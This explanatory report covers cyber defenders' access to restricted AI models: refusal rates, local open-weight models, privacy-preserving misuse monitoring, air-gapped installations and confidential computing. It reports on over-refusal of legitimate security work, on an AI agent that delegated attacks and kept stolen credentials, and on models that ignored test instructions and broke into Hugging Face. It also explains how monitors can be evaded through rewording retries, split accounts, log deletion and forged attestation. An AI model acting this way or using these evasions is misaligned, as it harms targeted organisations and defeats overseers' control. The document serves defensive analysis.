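Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. When students mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team, the model refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers reworded requests to remove these statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since models sometimes answer a request they refused the first time. But the researchers plausibly suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A trusted-access programme avoids this problem because the provider checks who owns the account and doesn't have to rely on what the user types.

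The study tested models from 2024, so its percentages should not be applied to current models. It does show that local models can refuse too. Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model of the three, refused 6.6% of the requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even a low refusal rate can be a problem for an agent, which may not be able to reword a refused request or find another way to do the job. If an investigation takes 50 steps and the model has an independent 2% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A team that measures only single requests could badly underestimate how often its longer jobs will fail.

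### Preparing a local model before an attack

Rob T. Lee, writing on the blog of SANS, an institute that trains security staff, told companies to test a cyber-capable open-weight model before they need one. He wrote, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An exception process means asking the provider to lift a block and waiting for an answer, but the intruders at Hugging Face did much of their work over a weekend.

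The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, compared a local model to an incident-response retainer, a contract that reserves specialists' help in advance. It advised companies to check within a month that their chosen models can analyse malicious code during a live response, and to rehearse within three months an investigation in which a model refuses to help. A simple test is to give the local model the logs of an old break-in whose cause the team already knows.

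A local model also depends on an operating system, code libraries and other programs, as the Israeli business site CTech pointed out. The team has to check and maintain this software so that it can trust it before an emergency.

Lee's recommendation and the Cloud Security Alliance's are not independent, because Lee helped write the Alliance's briefing. He told his readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. More than 50 security leaders contributed to the briefing, and nearly 700 joined a call about the incident beforehand, so the idea clearly has support in the profession. But nearly all of this advice is based on a single break-in.

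Mari DeGrazia also wrote about the incident for SANS, in *When Frontier Models Say No*. She said that local models keep data private, can cut the cost of processing large volumes of it, and free investigators from providers' content restrictions and rate limits. DeGrazia teaches a paid SANS course on local models, which she promoted in the post. She still advised against using only local models, because the leading hosted ones are usually better.

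Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, likewise wanted a local model as a backup to hosted ones. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), she said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. This was an overstatement, because OpenAI had been running its trusted-access programme since February, but a company that applied only after discovering a break-in would still have to wait for approval. WWT reports that some applicants are approved within a business day, and says every company that defends software should enrol before it has an incident.

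### Four needs that defenders often combine

Defenders tend to give several reasons at once for wanting a local model. They may want fewer refusals, secrecy, offline use, or freedom from the provider's decisions. Trusted access deals well with only one of these. The table compares trusted access with running an open-weight model on rented servers and on the defender's own hardware.

| Need | Trusted access to a hosted model | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on own hardware |
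|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | Mostly met | Mostly met, if the host adds no filters | Mostly met, though some trained refusals may remain |
| Secrecy of unfixed flaws and credentials | Depends on the provider's data terms and security | Depends on the host's data terms and security | Met, if the hardware itself is secure |
| Use with no outside link | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Freedom from the provider's decisions | Not met | Free of the model's developer but not of the host | Met for the version already installed |

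Trusted access exists mainly to reduce refusals. According to WWT, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both allow malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). This was much of what Hugging Face needed, so verified status would probably have got most of its log through. But both companies still block command-and-control work for everyone, and the log contained many traces of a command-and-control channel, which an attacker uses to direct machines it has broken into. A filter that could not distinguish studying such a channel from building one might have blocked those parts again. The tier also matters, because OpenAI's Blue users get very few of the advanced answers that Red users get.

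Approving a hospital for API access does not resolve the secrecy concern, because its code and findings still go to the provider. A contract can limit how long the provider keeps them, but the provider's computers have to process the text to answer the request.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to use a local model in vulnerability research than in most investigations of past break-ins. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials and issued new ones, but a flaw in widely used software stays dangerous until its maintainers write a fix and users install it. A local model protects secrets only if the intruder can't reach the machine it runs on. Hugging Face's intruders had spread through several internal clusters of computers, so a team in that position would need clean hardware.

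Defenders can't use trusted access or a rented server from an air-gapped network. A power company, for example, might isolate the computers that control its plants. An engineer could carry files to a connected machine and use a hosted model there, but every transfer would weaken the isolation, and the company's rules might forbid such transfers. Hugging Face was not working on an air-gapped network, so its case is little guide to this need. Most defenders who want local models don't need an air gap. They can run a model on an ordinary company network and still avoid sending their data to an AI provider.

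Finally, defenders need freedom from the provider's decisions. Cisco Talos calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do, wherever its data is. Talos worries that a provider could tighten its policy or quietly update a model and break a security team's work overnight. Delangue added that a provider might flag a defender's account during an incident. Governments can interfere too, as when US export controls blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A local copy stays the same until its owner changes it, so a team can expect it to behave during an attack much as it did in testing.

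Talos wants defenders to have safeguards, but it wants each organisation to set its own. This is a much bigger demand than fewer refusals. Developers can reduce refusals for approved customers and still keep every power described in the previous section, but they would have to give up some of those powers to provide a model that nobody else can change or stop. Faster vetting and better filters would help a defender who only wants the model to answer, but they would not satisfy one who objects to the developer's veto.

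### What a local model costs

Running a model as large as GLM-5.2 takes a very expensive computer. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a set-up guide from the makers of a widely used program for running language models, lists the model at about 743 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Nvidia lists it at 753 billion. The version the guide treats as standard stores most parameters in one byte each, so the weights take up roughly 743 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 385 gigabytes for the text the model is working on and other overheads.

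GLM-5.2 can handle about a million tokens at once, but the guide recommends eight newer B200 chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each to do so. An uncompressed version uses two bytes per parameter, or nearly 1,500 gigabytes in total, and needs more than one such machine. The Nvidia version that Hugging Face used is about 465 gigabytes. The model uses only 39 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of arithmetic, but the computer normally has to keep all the parameters in memory because the next token may need different ones.

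Few hospitals own a machine like this. Cisco Talos warns that buying the chips can take months and that most security teams have nobody who knows how to run them. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because running open-weight models is its business. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a company with less hardware could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that four small desktop machines would be enough for GLM-5.2 itself, but neither cited any tests.

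DeGrazia's point about cost holds only for teams that would use the machine a lot. If each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log were 1,000 tokens, the log would total 17 million tokens. At the starting price of Claude Mythos 5.2, sending it once would cost $136 and sending it ten times $1,360, not counting the answers. A company that expects one serious break-in every few years would not save money by buying eight chips, but an investigations firm that reads logs every day might.

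Running the model locally also takes staff time. Users following the guide have to set how much text the model can read at once, how many requests it can handle at the same time and how much of the chips' memory it can use. If they set these too high, the model can run out of memory. The standard installation also downloads software from the internet, so on an air-gapped network someone has to fetch each piece on another computer, check it and carry it in, then repeat this for every update. Some updates affect speed and reliability, and the guide tells users to install newer software if they have certain problems.

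Talos suggests several ways to avoid buying a full-sized system. A defender can rent dedicated servers and choose the model, but these servers are often scarce and the data still goes off-site. Companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on the rules, and they would all need the same machines at once if the whole industry were attacked.

Talos also describes a hybrid, in which a program sends each request to a hosted model first and turns to a smaller local model if the hosted one refuses. This is probably the most practical choice for a team whose only problem is refusals. It doesn't keep requests secret, because the hosted provider receives each one before the model can refuse it. A team with secrets to protect would have to separate out its sensitive requests before sending any to the hosted model.

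The local model will usually also be less capable. Louie reported in June, in *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks*, that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of model ability, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face's work shows that such a model can be good enough to reconstruct a break-in. Using a weaker model to search for unknown flaws is riskier, because a team may never learn what the model missed.

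Finally, no provider watches a local model for misuse by a dishonest employee. The only records are those the organisation chooses to keep, and an administrator may be able to delete them. The organisation can send copies of the logs to a separate system that the model's administrators can't alter, and have someone else review them. Not all will do so, and in a small hospital's IT department, the person who installs the model may also be the only one who knows how to read its logs. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warned that companies are adopting open-weight models for their cost, privacy and control while many fail to address the risks.

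## Keeping records of use without reading customers' secrets

A hospital or bank that uses a hosted model has to send its code and findings to the provider. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered such customers a compromise. The model stays on the provider's servers, but records of the customer's prompts and the model's answers go into storage the customer controls. The provider's software searches those records for misuse, but its staff do not read them.

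Both companies built their systems for cross-request monitoring, in which software looks for misuse that shows only across many requests. This requires some record of earlier requests, but many customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them.

### Why providers want to store requests

Two conversations that could each be ordinary research can together look like preparation for a break-in. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it.

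A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the two conversations. Attackers can make the connection harder to find by using several accounts or giving each part of the work to a different AI agent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent, in an operation against about 50 organisations, delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

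Some cross-request monitoring works without stored text. Anthropic worries about attackers who reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of blocking each version, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the provider could notice the attempts by counting the blocks on the account. Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Counting blocks could miss Houze's example, because neither conversation has to set off a classifier.

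A provider that keeps the text of requests can also run a new filter over old ones, including those received before anyone knew what to look for. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that Anthropic began storing prompts from business customers who had expected zero retention. Anthropic said its reasons included catching new kinds of attack, finding new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms.

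### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for both models for 30 days. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, warned that this overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. Customers could not opt out, but they could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms.

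The rule also covered customers who reached the models through a cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* describes three settings for Amazon Bedrock. One stores nothing. Another may let AWS keep data for safety purposes without sharing it with the model's developer. The third lets AWS keep the data and share it with the developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only with the third setting, so if a bank had set its account to store nothing, AWS blocked its requests to these models. AWS would consider exceptions for individual accounts, in coordination with the developer.

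Thirty days is a long time for a security team to leave details of unfixed flaws on someone else's servers. A team that sent the model 20 findings a day would have about 600 stored there at any time. Anthropic could also keep flagged material for up to two years, and its approved reviewers could read it through a logged process, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

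Customers had other reasons to object. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Anthropic's reviewers might also not be allowed to see legally restricted material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions.

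OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in adopting the policy. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by The Next Web, that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers could keep zero retention and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

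Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced its own system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight members of that group had spent months on the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so Anthropic must have started before OpenAI's preview.

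Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with its argument for the 30-day rule. If Anthropic needs stored requests to find the most sophisticated misuse, it accepted that it would miss such misuse by these customers for several months. It reduced the risk by choosing which customers were eligible, limiting their use to their own internal business applications, and keeping its live classifiers on. It could also withdraw the arrangement.

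OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the technology consultancy Convective. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

### Whether the restricted models are included

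Defenders probably send their most sensitive findings to the restricted Mythos models, and Anthropic has made fewer concessions on retention for these. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The temporary zero-retention offer names only the Fable models. Access to Mythos can also affect other work, because Anthropic does not allow zero retention in any workspace with access to a Mythos model. A bank with Mythos access would therefore need a separate workspace for anything it did not want Anthropic to store.

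According to Willing's headline, Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1, but the company statement quoted in the article offers zero retention only for Fable 5.1. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards names only Fable models, but the safeguards may well cover Mythos too. FIS, a financial technology company that tests its systems through Project Glasswing, said in the announcement that the safeguards would expand that work and keep the stored data in FIS's own account. A Mythos customer would still need to confirm with Anthropic that it can use them.

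According to its data documentation, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer with advance written notice. A hospital could therefore keep zero retention for its ordinary work but lose it for GPT-6 Cyber.

### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a hospital with zero retention asks an OpenAI model to build an exploit for its patient-records software. According to Convective, based on OpenAI's customer guide, the system encrypts the prompt and answer if a classifier refers the exchange for further checking or a sampling rule selects it. It then writes them to the hospital's own Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage, where the hospital must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps no copy, only an index entry showing where the record is. The hospital can add its own key so that OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.

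OpenAI's software can read the stored exchange alongside related ones. If it finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives the type of activity and a severity rating, but not the text, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital receives the full alert and can look up the exchange. To appeal, the hospital can send OpenAI the relevant text, but this may be a hard choice because the text that would show the test was legitimate may also describe an unfixed flaw.

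Storing only some exchanges could leave gaps in the record of an attack. Suppose an attack consisted of three harmless-looking exchanges, no classifier referred any of them, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being stored at random. The chance of storing all three would be one in a thousand. Storing more exchanges from accounts already under suspicion, for example, would improve the odds.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on the system for September, and its data documentation now cites one. The documentation distinguishes several arrangements with similar names:

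| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's systems put the text | Who at OpenAI may read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | Nowhere, once the request is finished | Nobody |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Software only |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on systems OpenAI manages | Software only, unless the law requires human review |
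| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag | Software and staff |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

Safety Retention could matter a great deal to security customers because it allows OpenAI staff to read flagged text. OpenAI can impose it on a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but must first warn the customer in writing. That warning could give an honest hospital the chance to stop sending secrets, but it could also lead a dishonest customer to stop doing anything suspicious.

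### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system also puts prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage. Pogorelec reported that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after that. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the customer's traffic, which suggests that they cover more than OpenAI's selected exchanges. They check for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a login.

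When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from its storage or have it sent to the system that handles its other security alerts. The team then looks up the original exchanges and decides what happened.

Customers can use their own storage, use their own encryption keys, and require that all of Anthropic's review be automated. They choose each protection separately. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing, reading and moving the data.

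On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays within its systems. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon would not have to trust another company to store them. Microsoft's cloud was not yet supported when the beta opened.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ over who acts on an alert. OpenAI can't see the text, but it gets enough information to restrict an account. In Anthropic's description, the alert goes to the customer, whose staff confirm misuse or dismiss a false alarm. Anthropic describes no separate process for appealing these alerts. It still runs its live classifiers and enforcement systems on all traffic.

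In August, before Anthropic's revision, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Since then, Anthropic seems to have gone further than OpenAI by giving the customer both the case and the alert.

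### Staff cannot read the records, but software can

Both companies promise customers privacy from their employees. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the companies' software still has to read the text, wherever the customer stores it.

Giving the customer an encryption key does not change this. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes an existing product in which OpenAI's systems call the customer's key service to decrypt data when they need it, using permission the customer has given in advance. If Private Safety Processing handles keys similarly, a hospital could make its stored records unreadable by withdrawing permission, but OpenAI could then no longer monitor them.

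Confidential computing could reduce how much the customer has to take on trust. Data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of a computer, and the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running there. The key service can then release a key only to software on an approved list. Anthropic has described a design for running models this way. Tetali argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the same tools could support strong safety checks without routine human access to customers' data.

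Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds such systems, acknowledged that the remaining problems include software updates, incidents and appeals. A program that reports only a category and a severity could report more after its next update, so someone would have to check every new version. Users must also trust the company that made the chips, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

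Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design when DeepLearning.AI compared them. Without an audit, a hospital must rely mostly on the provider's claim that the monitoring software sends back only a label.

Keeping records in the customer's own cloud account also creates risks. An intruder who got into the account and obtained the keys could read up to 30 days of security work. A court might also demand the records. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect zero-retention customers, because it held none of their data. Neither company has explained whether a court hearing a lawsuit against it could demand logs in a customer's storage.

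### When the customer is the attacker

These systems suit an honest customer. Anthropic said some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business logins. If a thief is using a hospital's account, or the hospital's own AI agent is breaking into systems it was told to leave alone, the hospital wants to know. Its security team can look at the text, ask colleagues what they were doing and disable the key. The team may well judge the case better than a reviewer at Anthropic.

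If the organisation itself wants to attack someone, an alert sent to its security team warns the attacker. The same could happen at an honest company if a dishonest employee receives the alerts. An administrator who controls the storage might also delete records early or withdraw the key. OpenAI's index could reveal that a record was missing, and that might justify suspending the account, but the missing text could have been the only evidence of what the customer had done.

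Keeping each customer's records separate may also make it harder to spot a criminal group using several customers' stolen logins against the same target. If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity from each account, it may see several similar alerts without learning that they share a target. Its software could perhaps compare the text before producing the alerts, but that would mean combining records the customers had chosen to keep apart.

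The alerts are also less useful for monitoring customers whom OpenAI has approved to build exploits. A hospital that uses GPT-6 Cyber to test its own software may set off alerts about exploit development all day. The alerts leave out the details OpenAI would need to find out whose systems the exploits were for. Preventing misuse by these customers therefore depends heavily on the checks OpenAI makes before approving them and on filters that act while a request is in progress.

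Customer-controlled records don't help a team on an air-gapped network. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that vetted US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud set aside for government and other regulated work. Agencies can use the model in this more tightly controlled cloud, but they still need a network connection to reach it.

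## Running a developer's model inside an isolated network

A developer could serve teams on isolated networks by installing its model there and locking the hardware so that the customer can't copy the weights. The customer could then use a closed model, one whose weights are unpublished, and the customer's secrets would stay on its own network. The developer would give up live monitoring and the ability to cut off access immediately.

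Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all let customers run closed models on networks the companies can't reach. They could do the same with their restricted cyber models if they accepted the risk, so API-only delivery is a choice.

### Three installations beyond the developer's reach

Google sells such installations as an ordinary product. Google Distributed Cloud is a system of servers and software that runs in a customer's own data centre, and its air-gapped version works with no outside connection. Google made its Gemini models generally available on that version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud says the system ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks and describes it as "fully managed". But Google's engineers can't log in remotely to an air-gapped site, so people there have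 to do the maintenance and bring in each update.

The security company Elastic has built its products into the air-gapped version for government agencies, defense organisations, banks and telecoms companies. Its software passes alerts to the local Gemini model, which groups related ones into an account of a single attack and answers analysts' questions about it. Elastic sells this service and gives no test results for Gemini's part in it. But sorting alerts takes much less hacking skill than building exploits, so a general model may well be good enough. Google reserves other Gemini models for vetted defenders and offers them through its connected cloud.

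OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. By August 2025, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which called it OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI was therefore willing to place a commercially valuable model inside a customer's classified network. But o3 is a general model that predates OpenAI's cyber programme, so this does not necessarily mean OpenAI has accepted the same risk for GPT-6 Cyber.

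The third case, Claude Gov, is the best documented, because Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) went to court over it. Anthropic trained this version of Claude for national-security agencies, and the department began using it through contractors' platforms in March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the arrangement worked.

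Claude Gov's live safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but, unlike the commercial version's filters, can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is a contract. By January 2026, that policy allowed offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic had agreed to let a customer use its model to hack targets that Anthropic couldn't see.

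| | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | o3 at Los Alamos | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | The customer's data centre | A supercomputer on a classified network | Contractors' platforms inside government networks |
| Who can watch use | People on the site | People with access to the classified network | The government and its contractors |
| How a new version arrives | Someone brings it across the air gap | Someone brings it onto the classified network | Anthropic supplies a replacement, which cloud companies and the department test first |
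| Restricted cyber models | Google offers them through its connected cloud | No; o3 is an older, general model | Claude Gov is a separate model, though its policy allowed hacking |

Mythos may have gone further than the table suggests. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency, who were at least adapting models for particular uses. The agency may not hold the weights, since it could be reaching the model through a government cloud. Still, the arrangement suggests that a developer could also keep some contact with an isolated customer by sending its own staff inside.

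Other developers have followed Anthropic onto the Defense Department's classified networks. OpenAI did so early in 2026, and Google has reportedly signed a deal to supply the department with Gemini for classified work, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said "I need redundancy" (Fortune, 2026) and wanted several suppliers on identical terms.

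The government cases don't show that developers would trust ordinary defenders with their models, because a nuclear weapons laboratory is far better guarded than a hospital. Google's product is a more useful precedent for such defenders because private companies can buy it.

### Can a developer switch off an installed model?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began over contract terms. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude, while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws in two courts. Both cases raised the question of whether a developer can change or disable a model after installing it on someone else's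 isolated network.

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior before or during a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In the memorandum that justified the label, Michael also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

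Anthropic's lawyers replied that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch". According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its staff can't log in to a department system, see how the department uses the model or send it undisclosed changes. An installed model is also static, so it can't drift. Anthropic can influence the department's use of a model only before installation, and the government tests every model before using it.

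Michael then listed ways he believed Anthropic could affect a model both before and after delivery. He mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearance who might have access to an installed model. The company answered that only the department could give them access, and that the department would supervise their work.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company "undisputedly" lacked back-door access, and that the department had retreated from this part of its case. The department also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic, an interested party, supplied the evidence about access. But the department ran the systems and had good reason to contradict the company if it could, so its failure to do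 so is fairly convincing.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, without needing to find that Anthropic could reach an installed model. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The department would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

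Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive sabotage and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical question, because a developer may have no control over an installed copy but still have considerable control over the next version. That control matters to defenders because newer models find flaws that older ones miss. Customers can test a new version before installing it, as the department did, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in situations nobody thought to try.

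A customer can also reduce its dependence on one developer by preparing to use several models. Axios reported that US Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and network defense, is building systems that let it switch between models from any supplier, including open-weight models from China. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that switching models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

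### How confidential computing locks the weights

The lawsuits were about Anthropic's power over Claude, not whether the department could copy it. A developer would worry much more about copying if the customer were a bank or power company. Confidential computing can protect a customer's data from the provider, and it can also protect a developer's weights from the machine's owner.

Suppose a power company wants a cyber model on the isolated network that controls its plants. A typical design would work like this:

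1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the company the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The company starts the machine. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The chip produces a statement containing the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. The statement includes a random number the developer has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
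4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the developer sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected part of that machine can read it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering requests. The company's administrators can use the model, but they can't read that memory.

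A large model runs on several chips at once. Each chip's identity has to be verified, and the machine has to protect the data passing between chips.

The air gap complicates the exchange with the developer. Someone could carry the signed statement out on a disk and bring the encrypted key back, but the protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a restart might require another trip, perhaps during an attack. The developer could avoid this by installing a sealed key server at the site, or by letting the machine store the key in a form that only the same approved software on the same hardware can unlock. The model would then be available after a power cut, but the developer could no longer refuse a restart.

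Google already offers something similar with Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA says its confidential computing protects sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access and keeps the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted. Because NVIDIA is describing its own product, a developer would want outside experts to try to extract the weights before trusting the system with a model like Mythos.

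If the lock works, an administrator can't copy the weights to a portable drive, and a thief who takes the disk gets only an encrypted file. The lock can also keep the developer's safeguards in place. If the developer includes its classifiers in the approved software, removing them changes the fingerprint and the machine no longer gets the key. The developer can also approve only software that doesn't allow retraining, so the customer can't train away the model's refusals. An ordinary offline copy offers neither protection. Someone would still have to carry in updates to keep the classifiers current.

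### Where the lock fails

Cloud companies keep their computers in guarded buildings, which helps keep attackers away from the hardware. With an offline model, the customer owns the building, so a dishonest customer could open the machine and attach instruments to the connections between the processor and its memory. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors in the laboratory.

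The chip's signing key would be an especially valuable target. An attacker who had it could make an unprotected computer produce a false attestation. The developer would then send that computer the key to the weights, and the attacker could copy the weights.

Most hospitals don't have the skill or the motive to do this, but a hostile government could buy or steal a hospital's machine. Developers could require tamper-evident seals, cameras and surprise inspections. They could inspect a few dozen installations, but hundreds would be much harder. A developer could also use the lock only at sites whose guards it already trusts, as an extra defense against insiders.

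Software flaws could be as serious as physical attacks. The approved program has to accept requests from the customer and return answers, and a mistake in it might let someone read the protected memory. The customer would have a model that is very good at finding such mistakes. The developer could use the same model to search its own code first, but a single serious flaw that it missed would be enough for an attacker.

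Confidential computing does not prevent misuse by authorised users. The chip can confirm which software is running, but not why an employee wants an exploit or whose computer it will be used against. An employee could ask for an attack on a competitor's software and carry the answer out of the building. Classifiers might block that request, but they would have to allow many similar ones because the model is meant for authorised attack work.

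An air gap would stop a model that ignored its instructions during a test from reaching the internet, which OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face. But the model could still damage machines on the same isolated network. At a power company, those machines might be the plant's controls, so the company should keep the model away from the real controls and test it on copies.

### Handing over the logs later

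A developer that can't monitor a model live on an isolated network could ask to see records of its use afterwards. Claude Gov's risk scores are an example of such records kept on a government network, though the developer never receives them.

The sealed software could record every request and answer, and include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If the customer changed or removed an entry in the middle, the fingerprints would no longer match. A count of entries, stored where the customer can't alter it, would show whether someone had deleted the latest ones. The customer could still destroy the whole log, but the developer would know that entries were missing.

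The main weakness of reviewing logs periodically is the delay. If the customer hands over its logs every 30 days and the developer takes five days to review them, the developer would discover misuse between five and 35 days after it happened, or 20 days on average if misuse is equally likely on any day. A criminal could build and use an exploit well within that time. Late logs could still help investigators after an attack and deter employees who expect to get caught. They could also reveal misuse spread over several weeks, because the developer's software could examine a whole month of requests together.

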